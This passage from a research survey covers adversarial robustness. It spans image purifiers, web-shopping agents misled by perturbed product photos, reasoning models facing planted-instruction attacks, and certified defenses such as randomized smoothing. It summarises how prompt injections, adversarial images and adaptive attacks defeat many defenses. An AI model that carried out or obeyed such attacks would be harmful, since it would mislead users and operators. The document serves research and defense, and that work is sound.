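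The shrinkage is strong in directions that lead away from natural images and weak in directions along which natural images vary. Liu and Wei measured it with random noise, which lies mostly in directions where it is strong, but an attacker can look for directions where it is weak. This unevenness would help explain why low-frequency attacks work so well against diffusion purifiers.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test in July 2026. They added five random patterns of noise to an image and recorded how each value of the purified output changed. If the purifier had canceled the noise, the values would have stayed the same, but few did. Many moved in the same direction whether the added noise was positive or negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly smooth it into a consistent shift.

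Some of those consistent shifts may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues compared all five noisy outputs with the same baseline, and each of the six was an average over ten random purification runs. If the six averages differed only by chance, the baseline would be the highest or lowest a third of the time, and all five changes would then point the same way. Excluding very small changes makes this less likely but may not prevent it for diffusion purifiers, whose outputs vary a lot between runs. Liu and Wei's distance measurements are stronger evidence that purification does not restore the original image.

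### Flow-based and compression-based purifiers

Collaert and colleagues' FlowPure replaces the diffusion model with a network that learns to move an image along a straight path from one distribution to another. One version learns to move attacked images directly to their clean originals, using pairs made with PGD or the C&W attack. It adds no noise and always gives the same output for a given image. Against attackers who ignored the purifier, it beat the diffusion purifiers without lowering clean accuracy.

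The other version does not need to know the attack. It mixes 85% of the image with 15% random noise, then follows the learned path back toward natural images, adding fresh noise along the way. Collaert and colleagues added the fresh noise to make the path harder for an attacker to predict. Under DiffHammer, this version did best of the purifiers they compared, but it also lost much of its robustness. They did not test it with fixed random draws, so its lead could come from better purification or from less predictable noise.

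Lossy compression discards small details with less computation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested it on ImageNet against attackers with full access to the compression model. JPEG gave almost no protection, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with 0.24% accuracy at 8/255. Learned compression models did better when they were trained to produce realistic output, filling in plausible texture where the original detail was gone. With CRDR, a model with adjustable realism, accuracy was 8.60% at the low setting and 21.18% at the high setting.

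These compression models are deterministic, so the gain can't come from random draws. Räber and colleagues also argue that it doesn't come from masked gradients. One of their attacks replaced the compression model's gradients with those of a separate network trained to imitate it, and the realistic models still did better. But their attacks used ten PGD steps by default, which is few for a defense that contains a complicated generator. The realistic models' gradients are probably harder to follow, so more steps might lower their figures more than those of the other models.

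Räber and colleagues' results aren't directly comparable with those for FlowPure, which Collaert and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarial training on ImageNet is a closer comparison. At 4/255, the best compression model scored 39.00%, while the best static network in Bunzel's compilation scored 62.12%.

### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

AI agents that shop or browse often work from screenshots, and anyone who supplies a picture for a page can try to influence them. Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers in this setting in November 2026 (*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*). They asked an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, to pick a named product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker could change each pixel value in one wrong product's photo by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the product recognizable. Without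 a defense, the attacks made the agent pick that product on 43 of 60 pages.

Diffusion purifiers usually shrink their input to 256 by 256 pixels, which is harmless for a photograph of one object but not for a page full of small text and pictures. On questions about text in photographs, a purifier that resized its input lowered the agent's accuracy on clean images by 35.7 percentage points. Running the same purifier on overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the drop to 4.0 points.

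The web-shop tests also show the trade-off in choosing the noise level. Lin and colleagues ran a simple diffusion purifier at several fixed noise levels, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. The attackers in this test did not know about the purifier.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
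| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

Some purifiers are designed to avoid the trade-off by estimating how much noise each input needs. One, SSNI, scored 56.7% on attacked pages, while a fixed noise level with the same loss of clean accuracy scored 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the researchers added smooth, low-frequency perturbations, because these resembled ordinary image content. Another purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise in the regions that the agent's vision system responds to most. Removing this targeting made no clear difference to clean accuracy or robustness.

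Lin and colleagues then attacked the defenses directly with an adaptive attack, which ran for 60 steps on the page it would be tested on. It used exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers and BPDA through JPEG. Each figure for attacked pages is based on 60 pages. The last two rows are fast versions of Divide-and-Conquer that denoise in four steps, and the second uses more noise outside the selected regions.

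| Defense | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed level 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

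The adaptive attack removed most of the protection that JPEG and random noise had seemed to provide. Both defenses ended up below 20%, the score an agent would get by picking at random. The diffusion purifiers lost about 30 points or more, except for the version with extra noise, which lost 8.4 points.

The diffusion figures are upper bounds, and the attack had probably not reached its full strength. On a subset of 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for the fixed-level purifier and by 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. They did not extend the attack on the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain figure in the table. On ten pages, raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 did not clearly strengthen the attack against either purifier they tested. This can indicate poor gradients, but ten pages are too few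 to tell.

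## Language and vision-language models that reason before answering

A reasoning model revises its interpretation of an image without altering it, whereas purifiers repair the image before a classifier labels it. The model writes out intermediate steps in text and may reject its first guess before answering. This revision needs no training against a particular attack, and the user can ask for more of it at test time. Longer reasoning protects well against some kinds of misleading text, but much less well against perturbed images.

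### How written reasoning changes an answer

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, which turns the image into features, with a language model that takes those features and a question as input. It generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. By the end of the question, the model already assigns higher probabilities to some answers than to others. If it is classifying an insect, for example, and then generates a sentence describing a long snout, that sentence can change those probabilities just as a sentence in the question would.

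Let x be the image, r the reasoning text and a the answer. The probability of each answer is a sum over all the reasoning the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | r, x)

A perturbed image can make a vision-language model write misleading reasoning, or answer wrongly after sound reasoning. The perturbed image stays available at every step, as in a deep equilibrium model.

The choice of each token is discrete and often random, so an attacker can't simply differentiate through the reasoning. Attackers usually fix a wrong answer in advance and use PGD to raise its probability, which changes smoothly with the pixels. An attack that succeeds on the fixed text may still fail when the model writes freely. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) drove the loss on a target caption nearly to zero for some images, yet the model still described them correctly.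 A model may therefore resist such an attack because the attacker chose a poor objective.

### Misleading text with a checkable answer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the amount of computation by requesting more or less reasoning effort, and did not adversarially train the models for the tasks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model output the number 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

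One attack filled the block with worked examples that ended in the attacker's answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. When the target was seven times the correct answer, the success rate first rose with more reasoning, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. In another task, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output a particular word. More reasoning cut the success rate to zero in most settings.

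A white-box attack was harder to resist. It used gradient descent to choose the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the block, which gives an attacker more freedom than typing text. The objective included a sampled chain of reasoning as well as the wrong answer, so the attack partly accounted for the revision. More reasoning helped in nearly all tasks, but a handful of unrestricted vectors succeeded almost every time. When Zaremba and colleagues limited the vectors to a normal length, an attack with enough of them still worked well at the levels of reasoning tested.

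More reasoning helps on average, but not always. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs of median length. The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker can also try to cut the reasoning short, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, extended the result to 12 smaller open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by forcing an answer when a model reached its limit and adding the word "Wait" if it tried to stop early. Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. However, longer reasoning makes the models less robust when attackers can see the intermediate reasoning.

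In most of these tests, the attack is readable text, and the prompt tells the model which text to ignore. One published chain of reasoning shows why that helps. The model first proposes 42 as a possible answer because all the examples end in 42, then identifies the examples as part of the block it should ignore and multiplies 66 by 53 correctly. A pixel perturbation contains no such text for the model to identify and ignore.

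### Adversarial images and the RICH hypothesis

Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on Attack-Bard, a dataset of 200 photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, computed to fool Google's Bard chatbot. More reasoning raised accuracy on these images, but also on their clean versions. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack success rate at 46% initially and 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. That is a difference of 14 images in 200, under a transfer attack that was not computed against o1.

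McDonald and colleagues proposed an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). It predicts that extra computation at inference helps more when the components of the attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model can follow an instruction to ignore a perturbation only if it still represents the rest of the image reasonably well. Adversarial training makes attacked images more familiar to the model, so it should make reasoning at inference more useful.

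They illustrated this by splitting the work between two models. A vision-language model described each Attack-Bard image, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone. Given an attacked picture of an American coot, a water bird, a model without adversarial training described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude answered "seashore" whether its reasoning budget was small or large. The most robust model described a black bird on the water, possibly a duck, and Claude got the right answer with the larger budget. Across the dataset, extra reasoning did not help when the descriptions came from the non-robust model.

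### PGD steps at each level of computation

The main white-box test compared three related models. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA had a vision encoder fine-tuned on perturbations of up to 2/255, and Delta2-LLaVA was adversarially trained at 8/255 during both pretraining and instruction tuning. In a separate test of visual question answering under attack, they scored 0%, 23% and 61%, respectively.

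McDonald and colleagues asked each model for one word describing an object's shape, color or texture. The attacker used PGD to produce a chosen wrong word, such as "cube" for a soccer ball. The defense repeated a sentence giving the correct description K times and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attack needed across 12 combinations of image and property.

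| Budget and model | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 16/255, FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| 16/255, Delta2-LLaVA | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 64/255, LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 64/255, FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 64/255, Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At a budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the number of steps by 19% for LLaVA-v1.5, 37% for FARE-LLaVA and 149% for Delta2-LLaVA. This supports the prediction that robust models gain more. The evidence that a smaller budget helps weaker models is less clear. FARE-LLaVA gained 8.4 steps at 16/255 and only 2.5 at 64/255, but the relative gains, 45% and 37%, are close.

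This experiment provides little evidence about self-correction, because it adds computation by lengthening the prompt, and the prompt contains the answer. A model that ignored the image and copied the text would be perfectly robust. Much of Delta2-LLaVA's gain came from including the correct description once, and the further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is small compared with standard errors of 8 to 10. A version with a slightly different prompt and twice as many runs showed a clearer rise, from 39.7 steps at K = 1 to 61.1 at K = 5. Replacing the description with random text also delayed the attack on Delta2-LLaVA, but the delay was smaller and irregular.

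The number of steps measures how hard an attack is to find, while robust accuracy depends on whether one exists within the budget. At 64/255, eight times the usual budget on CIFAR-10, the attack on Delta2-LLaVA visibly turned the ball into something like a cube, so a person might also give the attacker's answer.

In a second white-box test, researchers planted a written message in the image and used PGD to make the model repeat it. Telling the model to ignore text in the image made LLaVA-v1.5 easier to attack and hardly affected FARE-LLaVA. For Delta2-LLaVA, this instruction raised the attacker's final loss from 12.4 to 21.1 when the researchers started the model's reply with a correct description of the picture, but only from 11.3 to 12.3 when they used random tokens instead.

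### Written reasoning on transferred images

McDonald and colleagues also tested actual reasoning on Attack-Bard by asking five models to label each image either immediately or after writing up to 500 tokens. The first three models in the table chose from 30 labels, and the last two from 1,000. The gap is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on attacked ones.

| Model | Clean, without → with reasoning | Attacked, without → with reasoning | Gap, without → with reasoning |
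|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 31.5 → 37.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 5.5 → 5.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 → −0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 36.5 → 41.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 44.0 → 49.5 points |

Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly on attacked images at the paper's 1% level, which McDonald and colleagues take as support for RICH. The contrast is weaker than the significance test suggests, because LLaVA-v1.5, which was not adversarially trained, gained 6.5 points and the adversarially trained FARE-LLaVA gained 9.5, a difference of six images.

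The gaps between clean and attacked accuracy suggest, more simply, that reasoning improved classification in general and that the robust models kept this benefit because the attack had little or no effect on them. Delta2-LLaVA was as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones before it reasoned, so there was no damage to undo. In the three models that the attack hurt badly, reasoning widened the gap.

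The same study tested longer reasoning in InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens per image brought a significant gain only after the researchers had fine-tuned its vision encoder on adversarial images. Additional results showed that more robust models did not always gain more. Encoders trained with a smaller perturbation budget, such as 4/255, were more accurate on attacked images after a single token of reasoning but gained less from further reasoning. These encoders had also lost more clean accuracy, which could explain the smaller gain. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the available benefit.

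Better encoders help in any case. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) trained whole models around encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial pretraining. Under strong attacks, these models' accuracy on visual questions was on average 11.7% higher than that of existing models with a robust encoder plugged in.

### White-box attacks on written reasoning

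*Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), an early white-box study, found that written reasoning gave some protection. On one set of questions, an attack on the answer left LLaVA with 36% accuracy when it reasoned first and under 1% when it did not. Depending on the model, 84% to 100% of successful attacks also changed the written explanation, so the reasoning tended to justify the wrong answer. An attack designed for models that reason removed much of the protection.

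Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, ran PGD at 4/255 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes out its reasoning. Accuracy on three sets of visual questions fell from 42–73% to 9–18%. The attack raised the probability of a wrong answer right after the question, before any reasoning, and continued until the final answer was wrong. An objective that also covered the reasoning might lower accuracy further.

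They then swapped the reasoning texts between clean and attacked images. This separates the two routes to an error in the formula above.

| Questions | Clean image, clean reasoning | Clean image, attacked reasoning | Attacked image, clean reasoning | Attacked image, attacked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 42.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 8.0% |
| MMVP | 72.7% | 31.3% | 40.0% | 9.3% |
| MMStar | 56.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

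Misleading reasoning lowered accuracy by 17 to 41 points even when the model was given the clean image, and the attacked image lowered accuracy by 4 to 33 points even after sound reasoning. Some reasoning texts probably state the answer outright, so these figures partly measure whether the model copies its own conclusion.

In the same table, giving the model a clean image after it had written misleading reasoning raised accuracy by 17, 22 and 6 points. On MMVP and MMStar, the model still recovered less than half of the accuracy it had lost. These were favorable conditions for a second look, because a real defender has only the attacked image.

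Chen and colleagues also tested three models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. The same kind of attack reduced their accuracy to between 0.3% and 11.3%. Replacing the vectors with zeros lowered clean accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, but never by more than about eight points. Because the vectors had so little influence on the answers, they were unlikely to correct wrong ones.

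### A second look at the same image

A vision encoder normally gives the same features each time it processes the same image. Rereading those features can't give the model new information about the object, although it may help the model use something it overlooked. But cropping or enlarging part of the image changes the encoder's input, so a perturbation computed for the whole image may not work on the crop.

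An attacker can prepare for this by averaging the gradient over many crops, a form of EoT. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make its attack transfer better. The researchers computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on public image encoders, then asked commercial models to describe the images. The descriptions matched the attacker's chosen content for 60% of images with GPT-6 Astra, 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 98% with the reasoning model o3. At 4/255 the attack remained weak against GPT-6 Astra.

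In some cases o3 detected suspicious artifacts but still described the false content. Detecting that something is wrong with an image does not reveal what the image originally showed. The test doesn't measure how much o3's reasoning helped, because it did not include a version of o3 without reasoning.

Even without an attack, models also make poor use of the chance to look at an image again. *Test-time Scaling over Perception* (2026) describes how a model that crops the wrong region early often goes on to justify what it found there, even though it could return to the full image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B interpreted the image at several points during its reasoning. The score fell almost to chance as the model reasoned, but additional training kept it at about 0.9. This weakness therefore depends at least partly on training, unlike the loss of information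 caused by a perturbation.

Models can correct themselves using general knowledge, which the attacker doesn't control. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models misleading reasoning to continue from. The models occasionally corrected it, often without using the image. One reasoned that a kite is usually high in the sky and so is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. This could help against an implausible wrong answer, but an attacker can choose a plausible one. Relying on general knowledge will also cause errors on genuine but unusual pictures.

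Something similar may happen without any written reasoning. Arokiaraj and colleagues perturbed 200 ordinary photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B detect a coconut in them, and succeeded with 38. By their measure, the perturbation moved the encoder's output toward "coconut" whether or not the attack succeeded. The language model's later layers then kept much of that shift when the attack succeeded and reversed it when the attack failed. They conclude that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds.

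The evidence for that conclusion is only correlational. They also sorted the images into groups partly by how well an attack on the encoder had worked, so the groups may have differed before the language model processed them. And a coconut is unlikely to appear in most photographs, which makes it an easy target to reject using prior knowledge.

Defenders can also vary the question instead of the image. *PDA* (2026) asks several paraphrased versions of a question, breaks them into simpler parts and combines the answers. In some of its published examples, most of the answers about an attacked image were still right, so the combined answer was too. An attacker who expects this can average the gradient over many phrasings, just as Zhao and colleagues averaged it over crops. *RECAP* (2026) has a model look at the image again as it reasons. It reports smaller losses of accuracy than a competing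 method under noise, heavy JPEG compression, missing patches and distracting objects, none of which are created using the model's gradients.

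## What can be proved about revision

The robust accuracies in the previous sections are only upper bounds. A proof can give a lower bound that holds against every attack within a given budget, including attacks nobody has tried. Proofs also show what revision cannot do, no matter how many rounds it runs.

### The limit on deterministic loops

Suppose a loop applies a revision step R to the input several times, and a classifier f then labels the result. If no step involves a random choice, the whole process is one function from images to labels:

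F(x) = f(R(R(⋯R(x)⋯)))

Like any classifier that gives more than one label, F has a decision boundary. If that boundary lies within the perturbation budget of a correctly classified image, some allowed perturbation makes the final label wrong. Adding rounds of revision produces a new function with its own boundary, so it removes adversarial inputs only if it moves the boundary far enough away.

Revision can move the boundary. In the linear example with averaged pairs, averaging doubles the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary for an image with a score of 0.4, from 3.3/255 with the static classifier to 6.6/255 with the revised one. But the one-number loop's boundary stays at exactly 0.5, however long the loop runs.

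Revision can also make the boundary harder to find. Thirteen rounds of the one-number loop reduce the gradient to zero in single precision. But an attacker who sees only labels can start with 0.45, labeled "low", and 1, labeled "high", and keep testing the midpoint. Ten queries locate the boundary within an interval about 0.0005 wide. The same search finds a boundary point between any two images with different labels. Finding one close to the original image takes many more queries, so a defense can increase the number of queries an attack needs without moving the boundary, as anti-adversaries did against SimBA.

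Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, work out where the boundary lies for an idealized diffusion purifier, which always returns the most probable clean image given the attacked one. Let x₀ be a clean image and x₁ an image of another class at Euclidean distance D. If the attacker moves x₀ straight toward x₁, then x₀ remains more probable than x₁ as long as the perturbation is shorter than

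D/2 + σ² · log(p(x₀)/p(x₁)) / D

where σ is the noise level and p is the density, which measures how common such images are. With equal densities, the attacker has to go halfway. If D is 4, σ is 0.5 and x₁ has 100 times the density of x₀, the limit falls from 2 to 1.71. At σ = 1 it falls to 0.85, so more noise leaves rare images less well protected. The full theorem compares x₀ with every image of another class, and also allows the purifier to return a different image of the right class. It assumes a perfect model of the data, so it does not certify a real purifier such as DiffPure.

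### Randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the label of a particular input. Randomized smoothing provides certificates for networks that are too complicated to analyze directly. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This label can differ from the one the network gives the input without noise, which makes smoothing a simple form of revision.

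Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it gives 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64.

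The formula follows from the worst case. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and p measures how much of the cloud gets the winning label, but not which part. The attacker benefits most when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the center of the cloud. Moving the center to that boundary puts half the copies on each side and ties the vote. With any other boundary, the attacker needs a shift at least as long.

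This argument depends on the base classifier only through p, so the base classifier can contain a revision loop. Certification uses no gradients, so obfuscated gradients cannot inflate the result.

An evaluator must estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, which limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius. Apart from the small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack within that radius.

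The Euclidean guarantee is weak against the usual ℓ∞ attacks. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163/255 to a single value, but only about 2.9/255 to each value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Covering every perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.5 would require the base classifier to give the winning label to about 99.975% of noisy copies.

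Larger images make the gap wider. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, which is only 0.33/255 per value on a 224 by 224 color image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only round regions, and that researchers have developed other kinds of noise to certify other shapes.

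### Denoising before the vote

Ordinary classifiers are inaccurate on very noisy images, which makes p small. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a pretrained diffusion model with a pretrained classifier, and treat each copy as follows:

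1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. Find the diffusion step with the same noise level, where σ² = (1 − α)/α, and multiply the image by √α to match what the model expects.
3. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image in a single step.
4. Classify the estimate.

Certification used 100,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 of each ImageNet image. At the reported speed of 825 copies per second, a CIFAR-10 certificate takes about two minutes on one processor. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the system abstains if the vote is too close.

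On ImageNet, this method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this method and three others. The first row shows an ensemble that Horváth and colleagues trained for smoothing, with no denoiser.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for smoothing | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
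| One-step denoising | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| One-step denoising, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier with smoothing | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

Carlini and colleagues also asked whether more denoising steps help. Classifiers did worse on the output of the standard diffusion process, which adds fresh noise after each step, than on the one-step estimates. The standard process produced sharper images, but it added some detail that was not in the originals, and sometimes that detail belonged to another class.

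The fresh noise seems to have been the problem, since a deterministic process with 18 steps did better than a single step. At σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, and another's from 50.8% to 54.0%. Carlini and colleagues did not compute certificates for this version, but a base classifier that is more accurate under noise usually gives larger certificates.

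DensePure keeps the fresh noise and averages out its effects. It runs a ten-step process 40 times on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote of the resulting labels. With this vote, more steps raised certified accuracy instead of lowering it. Xiao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, against 56.2% for one-step denoising. However, Carlini and colleagues, who proposed one-step denoising, report 63.0% for it, which cuts the gain from 8.4 points to 1.6. Against their figures, DensePure gains 5.1 points at radius 0.75 and nothing at 0.25. It runs the diffusion model 400 times for each noisy copy, compared with once for one-step denoising.

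In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. The model removes noise from an image assuming it belongs to each class in turn, and the class with the smallest reconstruction error is the prediction. They proved that a small perturbation can change the classifier's probabilities only slightly, but this proof alone cannot certify a radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was 0.156. They got the much better figures in the table by adapting the classifier to noisy images and adding randomized smoothing.

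They also tested repair. Purifying the noisy image before giving it to the diffusion classifier gave a certified accuracy of 68.8% at radius 0.25, compared with 82.2% when the adapted classifier worked on the noisy image directly. The more accurate method needs about a billion network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. The test used 512 images, so a certified accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points.

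Even a radius of 1.0 allows a change of only 4.6/255 per value when the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, and every method in the table certifies less than 39% of images at that radius. None of these figures guarantees robustness across the whole 8/255 budget. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because real decision boundaries are rarely as unfavorable as the flat one in the proof.

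### Certificates for equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model can have a certificate without random noise if its loop is a contraction with known constants. The fixed point then moves at most b/(1 − a) times as far as the image. Suppose the winning class leads every other class by at least m, and moving the state by some distance changes the gap between two class scores by at most c times that distance. The label cannot change as long as

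‖δ‖ < m(1 − a)/(b · c)

With m = 2, a = 0.9 and b = c = 1, the certified radius is 0.2. Lowering a to 0.5 raises the radius to 1.0 if the other values stay the same, but a stronger contraction restricts what the network can compute and may reduce the lead m.

The certificate must also account for where the solver stops. If one more step would change the state by s, the state is within s/(1 − a) of the fixed point. This error can affect both the clean and the perturbed image, so a safe calculation subtracts 2cs/(1 − a) from m. The certificate also needs a value of a below 1 that holds for every state and image, which an ordinary DEQ does not provide. Designs with guaranteed convergence, such as Sato's, are a more natural starting point.

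### From detecting an attack to correcting it

Some revision schemes first detect an attack and then correct the label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved how detection and correction are related. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of x.

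Any such detector yields a classifier that is robust on the same image at distance ε/2. Given a possibly attacked input x̂, the classifier works like this:

1. It runs the detector and returns the label if the detector accepts x̂.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ and returns that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

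Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The detector accepts x, so the search in step 2 has at least one input to find. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, where every accepted input has the right label.

The new classifier's error on clean images is no higher than the detector's, and its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. It needs no extra training data. However, it has to search a space with thousands of dimensions and find an accepted input whenever one exists, which can take impractically long for a neural network.

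Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a neighbor within ε/2 to which the classifier gives a different label. It may reject clean images, so the proof guarantees only that its clean accuracy is at least the classifier's robust accuracy.

These theorems can be used to check whether the results reported for a detector are plausible. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against Euclidean perturbations of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier then known had 30%. Most of these detectors were tested only against fixed attacks.

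The check can't prove that a detector is broken, because a very slow classifier might be more robust. But Tramèr knew of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone, and cited evidence that the amount of training data limits robustness more than computation does. The figures for certified defenses, which don't depend on the choice of attack, fit the factor of two well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255.

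A scheme that detects and then revises has to give the right label at the full distance ε, while a detector robust at ε guarantees this only up to ε/2. The scheme's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of static classifiers at the same budget. If the scheme is robust at ε, the converse theorem implies that it can be turned into a detector robust at 2ε, so claiming robust revision at ε is much stronger than claiming robust detection at ε.

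### ReabsNet

*ReabsNet* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2017) is a practical scheme that closely resembles Tramèr's construction. A "guardian" network decides whether an image of a handwritten digit is natural or adversarial. If it flags the image, a modifier runs the DeepFool attack against the guardian, changing the image until the guardian accepts it as natural. A "master" network then labels the result. The re-attack method of Morimoto and colleagues instead modifies the image until its label changes.

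On MNIST, ReabsNet classified 99.05% of clean images correctly, the same as the master network alone. Under an untargeted C&W attack in the Euclidean norm, accuracy was 0.1% for the master network and 98.3% for the full system. Under DeepFool, it was 0% for the master network and 70.9% for the full system.

The DeepFool result shows why the theorem does not apply here. The guardian detected 98.0% of the DeepFool images, but the system labeled only 70.9% correctly, so at least 27% were detected and given the wrong label. If the modifier stopped only when the guardian accepted the image, as intended, each of these errors is an accepted image with a wrong label. A robust detector cannot accept such an image within ε of the original. The modifier also does not limit its changes to ε/2, so some of the repaired images may have moved too far.

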